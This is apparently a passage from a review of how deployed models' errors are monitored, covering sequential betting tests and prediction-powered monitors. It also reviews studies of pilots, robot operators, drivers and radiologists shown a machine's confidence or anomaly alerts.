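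This keeps false alarms rare however long the test runs. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with 1 unit of money and monitor a model that stays within its limit. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, each stops on reaching 10 units. No rule for when to stop can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so on average the gamblers together hold no more than 1,000 units at any later time. So on average at most 100 of them ever reach 10 units. The chance of a false alarm over the entire run is therefore at most $\alpha$, even if the hospital checks the result after every patient.

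Suppose the error rate jumps to 30% on the first day. Every ten patients then multiply the money by $1.9^3 \times 0.9^7$, or about 3.3, so it passes 10 after 20 patients. A single error in an otherwise good run raises the money to 1.9, and seven correct predictions bring it back below 1. The effect of a one-off drop in accuracy therefore fades fairly quickly, although four errors in a row at the start would raise an alarm.

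The test reacts more slowly after a long period with few errors. After 100 patients at an error rate of 10%, the gambler in this example has less than 0.05 left. If the rate then rises to 30%, the alarm takes about 45 patients instead of 20, because the gambler first has to win back the lost money. The running sum in the braking system avoids this by never going below zero, but it lacks the lifelong limit on false alarms. Timans and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting the bet to the model's recent losses and betting nothing when the average of those losses is below the limit. They can also drop old observations, which speeds up detection but makes the estimates noisier.

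The method was tested mainly on image data. In one experiment, a growing share of pictures came from a different collection, and the monitor tracked how often an outlier detector misjudged them. With $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1, the betting test raised its alarm an average of 563 steps after the true error rate had passed the limit, across many detector settings. Comparing the running average of the errors with the limit took 408 steps, but it produced false alarms for 14% of the settings, while the betting test produced none. With ten observations per step, the betting test needed only 441 steps but far more observations. The method also worked on records from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out.

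Because this test uses outcomes, it can catch a model that stays confident while becoming wrong. Timans and colleagues assume that the true answer arrives after each prediction, but a hospital predicting death within 14 days has to wait up to two weeks before it can use a prediction in the test.

The average can also stay within the limit when the model gets worse for a small group of patients, if it gets slightly better for everyone else. A hospital could run a separate monitor for each group, but the false-alarm guarantee applies to each monitor individually, so twenty monitors at $\alpha = 0.1$ could produce up to two false alarms on average.

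### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

Confirming a diagnosis often takes a clinician's time, so a hospital may have reliable outcomes for only a small share of its patients. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that doesn't need these outcomes and instead uses the model's own uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. The uncertainty values must remain generally higher for wrong predictions than for right ones as the data change, but they don't have to be accurate. If the model becomes confidently wrong, its uncertainty stays low and the monitor raises no alarm.

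*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a deployed model's error rate by using a second model to guess the outcomes of many patients, then correcting the estimate with a few confirmed outcomes. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 12% among 1,000 patients. For another 100 patients, a doctor has confirmed the outcomes, and the deployed model was wrong on 16% of them, while the guesses would have implied 13%. The estimate from the guesses is therefore about three percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is $12 + (16 - 13) = 15\%$.

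This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. Bad guesses only make the estimate noisier, and the method then gives them less weight. But the confirmed cases must be a random sample of the same patients. If doctors review charts mainly when something has gone wrong, the correction will be too large and the monitor may report a deterioration that hasn't happened.

The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average error since deployment exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the average error before deployment by more than a set tolerance. As with betting, the limit on false alarms holds for the whole run. But Zhang and colleagues set that limit at 25% in most of their experiments, which is high for a system that might take a hospital's model out of service.

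Each step of the experiments supplied one confirmed outcome and 15 unconfirmed cases. In the first experiment, noise gradually degraded the images given to a classifier, and the true error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the confirmed outcomes raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' method raised no alarm in the period tested. In a second experiment, a language model began to receive questions it could not answer. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

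The guesses shorten the delay modestly, by between an eighth and a fifth, and better guesses shorten it more. The alarm came at step 509 on average when the weakest of five language models supplied the guesses, and at step 450 when the strongest did.

Averaging over the whole period since deployment makes the monitor very resistant to one-off drops but slow to detect a late decline. If a model has been wrong on 10% of patients for a year and then becomes wrong on 20%, the average takes 13 weeks to reach a limit of 12%, even if the hospital knows every outcome. Zhang and colleagues say that they aim to detect lasting deterioration, whereas the betting test targets the error rate at each moment. A hospital could restart the average every few months, but each restart brings a new allowance of false alarms.

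### From an alert to a decision about the model

These alerts concern the model and give a nurse no information about her patient, so they need a different recipient from the sepsis alerts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alerts for data stewards or a governance committee to review. Finlayson and colleagues, in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend a committee that combines expertise in the AI system with knowledge of how clinicians will use it. The committee must be able to act quickly, since switching off a model that still works also does harm if its alerts were helping doctors find sepsis early.

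In April 2020 the committee would have wanted to know whether the extra alerts were wrong, and betting is a fairly quick way to check. Suppose that 14% of a sepsis model's alerts are normally correct. Reviewers take a random sample of recent alerts and count each false one as a loss, with a tolerated false-alert rate of 86%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each false alert multiplies the stake by 1.07 and each correct one multiplies it by 0.57. If precision has halved to 7%, 100 alerts will typically include 93 false and 7 correct ones. These turn a stake of 1 into about 10.6, which is enough for an alarm at $\alpha = 0.1$.

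By the fourth week, the average hospital in Wong and colleagues' study had 57 sepsis alerts a day. Two days' alerts would have supplied the sample, though doctors would still have had to determine which of those patients had sepsis. To find the patients the model missed, reviewers would have to check people who never triggered an alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, about 1.5% of such patients had sepsis. At that rate, reviewers would have to read almost 70 charts for every case they found.

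## Pilots shown a trend in system confidence

A pilot who gets an icing warning while coming in to land may have only seconds to assess it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied whether pilots make better use of a decision aid when they can see its current confidence and how that confidence has changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid based on a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw its confidence updated continually.

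### Why the location of the ice matters

Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require almost opposite responses. An iced wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, at a higher speed than a clean one. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, normally pushes the tail down, which keeps the nose up. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, often just after the pilot has extended the flaps for landing. The pilot then has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one kind of stall for the other and moves the nose the wrong way makes the stall worse.

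Pilots often have little evidence about which surface has ice on it. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) warned that ice can form on tailplanes faster than on wings, and the crew cannot always see the tail. Even so, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered a survey said they detected ice mainly by looking for it (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*). An autopilot can also hide the effect of ice by correcting for it.

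Training does not always help. In 2005 Flight Safety Foundation described a study in which fewer than half of 40 newly hired airline pilots recovered the aircraft. They seemed to follow their ordinary stall training, which emphasises full power and losing as little height as possible, but recovering from a roll caused by ice requires giving up height to gain speed. An accident investigator writing for Informa Markets describes training videos about tailplane stalls as harmful for most aircraft most of the time, because such stalls are very rare and a pilot might apply the wrong recovery.

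This makes icing a demanding test of how people use advice. Pilots can compare the advice with the way the aircraft handles, and researchers can count the stalls that result from pilots' mistakes.

### What wrong advice cost in an earlier study

Sarter and Schroeder had already tested an icing aid without a confidence display. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. The information on the displays was correct 70% of the time.

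Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, published these stall rates without separating the two displays:

| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Correct | 18.1% |
| Wrong | 88.9% |

Correct information prevented some stalls, but wrong information caused far more. If the rates describe comparable approaches, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of approaches, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

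Wrong information was more harmful with the command display than with the status display, and it was also more harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar to the pilot. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and while choosing may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as if there were. A command removes this step by telling the pilot what to do. Sarter and Schroeder therefore favoured status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for commands when there is no time to think, for example once the aircraft has begun to stall.

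The mix of approaches also made the aid look more trustworthy than it would be in service. Half of the iced approaches had ice on the tail, so a message reporting tail ice was right about 70% of the time. If only one icing encounter in 100 affected the tail, and the aid still identified the location correctly in 70% of cases, it would report tail ice correctly in 0.7 of every 100 encounters and wrongly in 29.7. Only about 2% of those messages would be right. Alerts on the weld line were mostly false for the same reason, because the events were rare, but here a pilot who believes a false message may stall the aircraft.

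### The confidence-trend display

An overall accuracy of 70% doesn't help a pilot decide whether to follow the aid on a particular approach. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time in half of the situations and 50% of the time in the rest. A pilot who always follows it will be right 70% of the time. If the pilot's own judgement is right 75% of the time, following the aid only where it is right 90% of the time, and using their own judgement elsewhere, raises this to 82.5%. The improvement comes from knowing when to ignore the aid, so it depends on the pilot having other evidence to use. A pilot who could only guess between wing and tail would gain nothing from knowing that the aid's confidence was low.

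*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) describes the display as a line graph of the aid's confidence on the current approach and the previous four. The pilots without the graph knew that the aid was 70% reliable. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) calls the graph a "confidence trend display". Another trend display planned for the same cockpit would show how the ice itself was developing. The two are easy to confuse, but confidence in the icing estimate could fall while the ice stayed the same.

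As Price describes it, the line covers a much longer period than the running sums in the braking system, which add up evidence over a second or two. A graph with one point per approach can show that the aid has become less reliable since the morning, but not a three-second drop in its confidence. McGuirl and Sarter describe the information as continually updated, so the latest value may also have changed during an approach.

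### What the pilots did with it

The pilots who saw the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. Price reports that those without it made twice as many errors on the main task. The size of the benefit is unclear from that ratio alone, because a fall from 40% to 20% would prevent ten times as many errors as a fall from 4% to 2%. The pilots without the graph were also more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially when they were busy.

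The pilots with the graph were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. This may be the most useful result for the design of alerts, because the first response also tests the diagnosis. If a pilot responds as though the ice is on the wings and the aircraft becomes harder to control, that is evidence of tail ice. A pilot who believes the aid may wait for the response to work, while one who has seen that its confidence is low has a reason to try the alternative.

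They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is a little surprising if the other pilots had been told the correct overall figure. Perhaps those pilots adjusted the figure after seeing the aid fail, since 28 approaches are few enough that an unlucky run could mislead them. With an accuracy of 70%, the aid would be right on about 20 of them on average, but anything from 15 to 24 would be normal.

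It is unclear whether the graph took attention away from other work. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once in each session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took the equal result as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price rightly objects that a task that everyone fails cannot show whether one group had less attention to spare.

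### Did the trend help, or only the latest value?

The graph showed pilots both the system's current confidence and its recent history. No group saw the current value alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the history helped. The graph made a faulty aid safer to use, but because every group had an aid, we don't know whether these pilots did better than they would have unaided. That comparison would have been useful because the aid in the earlier study may have caused more stalls than it prevented.

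The current confidence value can change people's decisions even when they see no history of earlier values. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether they contained a target. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%, which matched the share of images with targets. On clear images, the students reported a target 77%, 52% and 34% of the time at those three levels.

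But when the aid was 75% confident, the students also reported a target on 63% of the clear images that had none, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss see this as a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. Some increase was to be expected, though, because a sensible observer needs less evidence to report a target when targets are common. The published averages imply that the students were right on about 70% of the clear images at this level of confidence, but they would have been right on 75% if they had answered "target" every time. They adjusted their answers in the right direction as the aid's confidence changed, but combined that confidence poorly with what they saw.

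The description of the aid also affected what students reported. When the images were poor and confidence was 75%, they reported a target on 20.3 of 24 images if the aid had been introduced as an advanced system, and on 17.8 if it had been introduced as obsolete.

Other people seem to have made no use of confidence information. Price tested several ways of displaying confidence, including numbers, bars and faces, on people choosing prescription drug plans. None changed trust or performance compared with no display. Choosing a plan means slowly comparing many details, unlike responding to ice, and Price suggests that the type of task may determine whether confidence information helps. Radiologists also got no measurable benefit from alerts in one of the tests described later.

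### A dip or a decline

The history helps only if pilots can tell a one-off drop in confidence from continuous deterioration, and McGuirl and Sarter did not measure whether they could. A pilot who looked only at the latest point on the line could still have stalled less often and estimated the system's accuracy better.

The trend line is hard to read because random variation produces apparent trends. If confidence varies at random from one approach to the next, any three successive values have a one in six chance of steadily decreasing. A pilot who flies 28 approaches sees 26 overlapping sets of three, so about four will look like a decline even though nothing is getting worse. Five falling values in a row are much better evidence, because the chance of that happening at random is one in 120 for each set of five. But if the decline is real, the pilot has by then flown several approaches with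 a deteriorating aid.

Designers can make the line steadier by averaging, but averaging changes the shapes that the pilot has to recognise. Taylor used the icing study as one of the models for a display that tells fighter pilots how well an automated system is handling a dogfight. The system revised its assessment several times a second, and he concluded that designers must slow such changes to a speed that people can follow. If a display averages the last five readings and confidence is normally 90%, a single reading of 40% will make the display show 80% for five readings. A momentary drop then looks like a smaller but longer decline. Also marking the individual readings would let the pilot see what had happened.

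Some of Taylor's pilots wanted his indicator of who had the advantage in the fight to appear only when their own side was on the defensive. Okamura and Yamada take a similar approach in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. They try to detect when a person trusts a system too much or too little and correct that trust with a cue, instead of displaying information all the time. Taylor reports that in one of their experiments, each of four kinds of cue improved people's calibration compared with no cue. With such a cue, the pilot doesn't have to watch a graph, but the system has to determine whether a low value matters.

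### Where the confidence came from

McGuirl and Sarter define system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". The confidence values in their experiment came from a designed scenario, not an OOD detector, so the pilots learned to use a number that was somewhat reliable. A real network's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs, and a pilot who has learned to rely on the graph may then be worse off than one who has only the overall figure.

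The icing network that Bragg and colleagues were developing shows how this could happen. It estimated the severity of icing from the aircraft's speed, attitude and control forces. In 230 simulated flights, its error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31% of the time. But its training examples came from the same 230 flights, and much of its accuracy depended on a model of the control forces that might not hold for a real aircraft. In separate simulations, the researchers found that long waves of rising and sinking air could reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does. A network trained without examples of such waves might wrongly report ice with high confidence, and a graph of that confidence would not warn the pilot.

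To test trend reading directly, researchers could show pilots the same low confidence value after different histories, such as four high values or a steady fall, and ask them to predict the aid's accuracy on the next approach. Some dips would have to recover and some declines continue, so that the researchers could check the predictions. Comparing these pilots with a group that saw only the latest value would show what the history added. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to readjust their trust whenever an aid's performance fluctuates, but the icing study shows only that pilots adjust better with a confidence display than without one. Experiments in which a robot's reliability drops temporarily come closer to testing how people respond when the drop ends.

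## Robot operators and drivers shown a machine's uncertainty

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University had people drive a robot down a hallway by remote control and deliberately made it unreliable for part of the way. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, asked the operators about their trust both during and after the drive, whereas most earlier work had asked only afterwards. Some operators could also see how confident the robot was. Yanco, Desai, Drury and Steinfeld describe the method, which the team used in a series of experiments, in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016).

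### A robot that misreads its signs

Five boxes stood along the hallway, each labelled with an instruction for the operator to pass on the left, pass on the right or turn round. The robot followed a programmed path but appeared to get the same instruction from a barcode on each box. The screen showed its reading beside the camera picture, so the operator could check it against the label. In unreliable stretches, the robot misread barcodes and passed boxes on the wrong side.

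Operators could switch freely between an automatic mode, in which the robot ignored their input, and an assisted mode, in which they steered with a gamepad and could easily override the robot. The top speed was 0.12 metres a second in both modes, so the sensible strategy was to leave the robot alone while it read the signs correctly and take over when it did not. Operators lost 20 points out of 100 when the robot passed a box on the wrong side, and up to $20 of the maximum $30 payment depended on the score and the time taken.

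Each operator made five runs of about 61 metres, each taking at least eight and a half minutes. The robot was reliable throughout the first run. In later runs it started out reliable, but its reliability then dropped for about a third of the way, either early, in the middle or late in the run. Every 25 seconds the operator reported whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same, so even the fastest run produced about 20 answers, including six or seven during any drop in reliability.

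In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco reports that 12 operators had no information about the robot's confidence and 16 did, with eight using each of two display designs. The displays showed low confidence, medium confidence or, at the highest level, that the robot was working as intended.

### Does trust come back?

Early drops in the robot's reliability hurt trust during the run more than middle or late ones did, but questionnaires after the run did not show this loss. Operators whose robot failed early had then watched it drive well for several minutes before answering, and people tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience. Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, changing more slowly than the robot's reliability.

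The effect of an early drop in trust depends partly on how the team measured trust. They plotted the answers over time and took the area under the curve. Suppose the curve is a running total of 20 answers, with each "decreased" counted as −1 and each "increased" as +1. If an operator answers "decreased" three times in a row, starting with the fourth answer, and "stayed the same" from then on, the area falls by 48. If the same three answers start at the fourteenth, it falls by only 18. But if three "increased" answers follow immediately, it falls by 9 in both cases.

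The larger loss of area after an early drop may mean that trust stayed low for longer rather than fell further, which would fit the finding about inertia. Either way, the operator spends more of the run distrusting a robot that has recovered. The result suggests that trust did not fully return soon after the robot recovered, although Yanco's summary gives no recovery time.

In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) had a robot guide people through a navigation task, and trust fell significantly in the second round after a single failure in the first. Marusich, Files and colleagues describe a more general pattern in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*. A person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, and failures change it more than successes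 do. They warn that trust can therefore lag well behind a system's changing reliability. However, most of the studies behind this pattern used systems of constant reliability that happened to succeed or fail on particular occasions, so they provide less evidence about how trust responds when reliability itself drops and then recovers.

### Some of the delay is reasonable

Even a careful observer would recover slowly after a failure, so slow recovery is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose a robot gets 90% of its tasks right when it is working properly and 60% when it is faulty. A failure is four times as likely from the faulty robot (40% against 10%), while a success is only 1.5 times as likely from the working one (90% against 60%). It therefore takes four successes to outweigh one failure.

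Recovery also takes longer to recognise than the fault. An observer who starts out believing at odds of ten to one that the robot is working, and changes their mind only when the odds reach ten to one the other way, needs about 15 tasks on average to recognise a fault and about 20 to recognise a recovery. If the robot does ten tasks a day, even an observer who makes no mistakes would need to see about two days of good work before concluding that it had recovered.

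*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a 2024 virtual-reality experiment on how people detect changes in a simulated robot's reliability, reports that participants reached a judgement before they had seen enough to be confident about it. With the numbers above, a person who decides that the robot is faulty after any failure in three tasks would be wrong about a working robot 27% of the time. An operator who is then slow to change that judgement would keep a working robot switched off because of one chance failure.

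Accurate information about the robot's confidence could help the operator notice sooner both when the robot gets worse and when it recovers, since the operator would no longer have to infer its condition from its successes and failures. An alert that appears only when something goes wrong helps less with recovery, because the operator has to assume that the robot has recovered when the alerts stop. In the hand-worked example of the summing detector, the alerts stopped even when confidence had only partly recovered.

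### Trust, reliance and performance

Researchers often use "trust" for three different outcomes. Reported trust is what people answer when someone asks them. Reliance is what they do, such as how long they leave the robot in automatic mode. Performance is how well the person and the machine do the task together, which here means wrong turns, collisions and time. The robot experiments measured all three, and they did not move together. The chapter in Mittu and colleagues' book reports these changes, each compared with a group that drove under the ordinary conditions:

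| Change | Reported trust | Use of the two modes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's confidence shown | No difference | More switching, better choice of mode | Fewer wrong turns and collisions, less time |
| Interface gives less awareness of the surroundings | Higher | More switching, more automatic driving, better choice of mode | More time |
| Easier driving task | No difference | More switching, better choice of mode | Fewer wrong turns and collisions, less time |

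Operators who saw the confidence display switched modes when the robot's confidence changed and made fewer errors, but their trust in the robot stayed the same. The chapter suggests that trust didn't change because the display never explained why the robot misread a label, and because the information it gave was at best neutral. An operator told that the robot cannot read signs from certain angles might have understood the failures better.

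In the second row, operators trusted the robot more when they knew less about what was happening around it, although they rated its performance lower. Yanco and her co-authors think that manual driving had become so difficult that operators let the robot do more of the driving, and so came to trust it more. They advise against making an interface worse on purpose to increase trust. The result is also a good reason not to treat higher trust as a sign that a safety display is successful.

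Operators' trust in a robot may depend more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found this pattern in a regression on many factors, though drops in the robot's reliability also affected both trust and the timing of mode switches.

The evidence for the confidence display is limited because the groups were small and differed in more than the display. According to Yanco, the operators without it had a mean age of 37, and those with it had a mean age of 22. Younger people may be better at driving a robot with a gamepad, which could explain some of the difference in collisions and time. Age alone is a less obvious explanation for why people switched modes whenever the robot's confidence changed.

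The sources also disagree about trust. A summary of the project's grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, reports that status feedback can improve trust but add to the workload. The 2013 abstract, the chapter and the slides all report that the confidence display changed the choice of mode independently of trust or without raising it. These three sources are more credible because they are closer to the experiment, though the summary may include results from other experiments in the project.

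Because the display increased workload, Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing, though neither group used such a display. It would demand less attention during normal driving, but the operator would rely on the absence of a warning, and the experiment could not show what happens when a warning fails to appear. The robot's failures were scripted, so presumably its confidence was too, as in the icing study.

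### Drivers who look away when the display is calm

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 Swedish drivers used a simulator of a car that drove itself through snow. Only one of two groups saw a continuous display of how able the car was to keep driving itself. Drivers with the display took over faster on average when they had to. They also spent more time looking away from the road and reported less trust in the car.

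Helldin and colleagues interpret the lower trust as better calibrated, which is plausible because a car that struggles in snow does not deserve full trust. But these drivers also watched the road less, so by that measure they relied on the automation more. They were probably relying on the car and display together, which a questionnaire about the car would not measure. A designer who read only the trust scores might conclude that the display had made drivers more watchful.

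*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that told drivers when the automation was uncertain. The simulator study compared drivers with and without the symbol while they also did other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction (time to collision). They also seemed more aware of what was happening around them. But they rated their trust in the automation higher, the opposite of what Helldin and colleagues found.

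Both displays improved safety, so the improvement cannot have depended on whether trust rose or fell. Trust may have moved in opposite directions because drivers in the two studies were rating different things. A display that often shows a car near its limits gives people reasons to doubt the car, whereas a system that shows when it is unsure may seem more honest and so gain trust. The studies also differed in their traffic, tasks and questions, so this is only a guess.

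An uncertainty display improves safety by showing drivers, who otherwise have to guess, when the car may need help. They can look up when the uncertainty rises and do other things while it is low. This works as long as the displayed uncertainty rises before the car fails. When it does not, the driver is more likely to be looking away than they would have been without the display.

A simple calculation shows how good the warnings have to be. Let $r$ be the share of failures that the display warns of, $w_0$ the share of time for which a driver without a display watches the road, and $w_1$ the share for which a driver with one watches it while no warning is showing. If every warned driver looks up in time, and a driver who is already watching always notices the failure, the display helps when

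$$r + (1-r)\,w_1 > w_0$$

Suppose drivers normally watch the road 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time when a display shows no warning. The display then has to warn of more than 60% of failures to make them safer. If it warned of 90%, drivers would notice 95% of failures. If it warned of only 40%, they would notice 70%, fewer than the 80% they would notice without a display. Such a low rate is plausible, since the logit-based detectors that Li and colleagues tested caught less than 40% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more but also cause more false alarms.

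The share $w_1$ can also fall with experience. After a month in which the display warned of every problem, a driver may watch the road 20% of the time, and the display would then have to warn of 75% of failures. A simulator session is too short to show whether this happens.

### What newer studies add

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports treating trust and reliance as separate, though they don't always differ in the way they did in the robot experiments. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of people using AI advice in risky or uncertain decisions. Only one, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors. In that experiment, trust ratings fell modestly, reliance fell less, and people still relied on the AI too much. Another study in the review found that describing a decision as risky changed stated trust more than actual reliance.

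In the robot experiment, by contrast, behaviour changed and trust did not. This could be because robot operators got a new confidence reading as they drove, could check the robot against the labels, and lost money for wrong turns. Someone who has only seen an adviser make mistakes knows it is fallible but not which advice to reject. This would also explain why the confidence-trend display helped pilots to reject wrong advice. None of the six studies formally measured how closely people's reliance followed the system's accuracy over time, so the review cannot establish whether this explanation is correct.

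*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) gave robot operators semantic information, which describes the robot's situation in meaningful terms instead of raw sensor data. With this information, operators switched the robot's level of autonomy faster when they needed to, much as Desai's operators switched modes more readily with the confidence display. The semantic information also lowered operators' perceived workload, whereas the confidence display had raised it. This may be because a low confidence level leaves operators to find out what is wrong, and a description of the surroundings saves them that work.

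The participants who trusted the system more also used teleoperation (driving the robot themselves) more. Perhaps good information about the robot's situation made them more willing to take the controls. If the researchers had inferred trust from time spent in automatic mode, they would have classified these participants as distrustful. A robotaxi company would have the same problem if it treated infrequent interventions by its remote staff as a sign of trust.

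## Radiologists given alerts about unusual inputs and confidence

The robot operators and drivers could see how uncertain a machine was, but not why. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) gave doctors alerts that named a reason as they looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays with an AI aid. An alert could flag that the aid's confidence was unusually high or low, that the X-ray differed from the training images, or that the aid's explanation looked odd. In the first study, eight doctors talked through their reactions. In the second, 33 radiologists judged X-rays with and without the confidence alerts.

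### Four kinds of alert

Four radiologists and four physicians from other fields took part in the first study. During a video call, each went through 26 X-rays, including two for practice at the start, while thinking aloud. Each slide showed an X-ray, the model's answer ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") and its confidence, on a scale from 50% (completely unsure) to 100%. If the answer was "pneumonia", the slide also had a saliency map of the areas that had influenced the model most.

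The slides imitated a working system, but no detector was running. The researchers picked the unusual cases by hand:

- For very high confidence, they chose X-rays on which the model's confidence was 97 to 99%.
- For very low confidence, they chose X-rays with 53 to 55%.
- For unusual input, they chose X-rays that looked like children's, because a model trained on adults may misjudge them.
- For unusual explanations, they chose saliency maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs.

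All the X-rays came from the image collection used to train the model, so the children's X-rays may not have been out of distribution.

Each alert was a short phrase with a coloured box around the unusual item, green for high confidence and red for everything else. Some alerts had a second slide with longer text and extra material, such as a bell curve of the model's usual confidence or examples of typical training images. Eight of the 24 test X-rays came with an alert. Radensky and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably far more than doctors would see in practice.

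### How the doctors read the alerts

One doctor found the wording of the alert about unusual explanations confusing because it suggested "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion". The alert was meant as a warning, but "unusual" can describe a rare insight as well as a fault. Radensky and colleagues conclude that the alert's text should make clear that the aid is less reliable in such cases.

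Another doctor understood the warning and trusted the aid more because of it, saying "It improved my confidence in the AI's abilities." The doctor reasoned that the system could at least detect that the highlighted area was probably wrong. That is a sensible reason to trust the alerts but not the model's answers, which are just as likely to be wrong as before. The drivers in the snow simulator may have made a similar distinction when they trusted the car less but relied on the car and its display together.

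A third doctor disliked the unusual-input alert, calling it "more of a nuisance than anything" if the system was "making an excuse for itself". In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, a radiologist had the opposite complaint, that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". A doctor may want to know when a model can't handle a case and still be annoyed by an alert that doesn't help with the patient.

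The doctor who had expected a brilliant conclusion saw no need for the unusual-input alert either, saying, "The confidence really says everything that I need to know." This mistake is more dangerous than annoyance, because a network can be highly confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Even a doctor who liked the alert took it to mean that the model had seen few children and its confidence was therefore lower. But the confidence figure on the slide came from the same model and was not adjusted for the alert. A fourth doctor had to read the text several times to understand it.

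Other doctors responded as the researchers had hoped. Four said they had disregarded the model's answer because of the unusual-input alert. Four said the high-confidence alert had made them reconsider when they disagreed with the model, and two doctors would then have looked for more evidence, such as a third opinion or earlier images. Two worried that this alert might push them towards the model's answer. They had some reason to worry, because at the threshold used in this study the model found 95% of pneumonia cases but also reported pneumonia in 42% of patients who did not have it.

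The longer versions of the alerts rarely helped. Most doctors learned nothing from the bell curve, and one thought it would "confuse the average clinician". Examples of typical saliency maps confused or failed to help all but one doctor. Adding a few words to the alert for odd explanations was more useful. Three doctors said the longer text had helped them, although two disliked it and two remained confused.

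These reactions suggest a short alert that states both the observation and its consequence, for example: "This X-ray is unlike those the model learned from. Its answer may be less reliable." Nobody has tested that wording, and the second sentence needs its own evidence, because an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong output. Radensky and colleagues suggest adding a recommendation to retrain the model on similar images. This would help whoever maintains the model, but a doctor with a patient waiting cannot act on it.

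### What radiologists and other physicians wanted

Seven of the eight doctors wanted the high-confidence alert. Opinions on the other three alerts varied by speciality. All four non-radiologists wanted the low-confidence and unusual-input alerts, while the radiologists were divided on the first and only one wanted the second. The alert about odd explanations was the least popular, though three non-radiologists wanted it.

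Radensky and colleagues think that non-radiologists rely more on the aid and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. Radiologists can also often see the problem themselves. Without an alert, one doctor noticed that the saliency map highlighted the patient's neck and head, and still judged that the patient might have pneumonia. Attitudes to AI may matter too. Radensky and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists, more than other physicians, rated an expert's advice lower when they believed it came from an AI.

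Each group had four people, so one or two different recruits could have changed the pattern. Familiarity with AI may also explain part of the pattern, because the three doctors who knew most about AI were the most positive about the unusual-input alert.

The split creates a problem for designers because the physicians who most wanted the alerts have less expertise than radiologists to rely on when they set the model's answer aside. For these physicians, an alert might be more useful if it included an option to send the X-ray to a radiologist.

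### The test with 33 radiologists

The second study tested only the confidence alerts, partly because the radiologists in the first study had liked them best. Each participant judged 18 X-rays in an online survey after three practice images. Nine came with an aid that gave alerts and nine with an aid that did not, in random order. Both aids always displayed the model's confidence.

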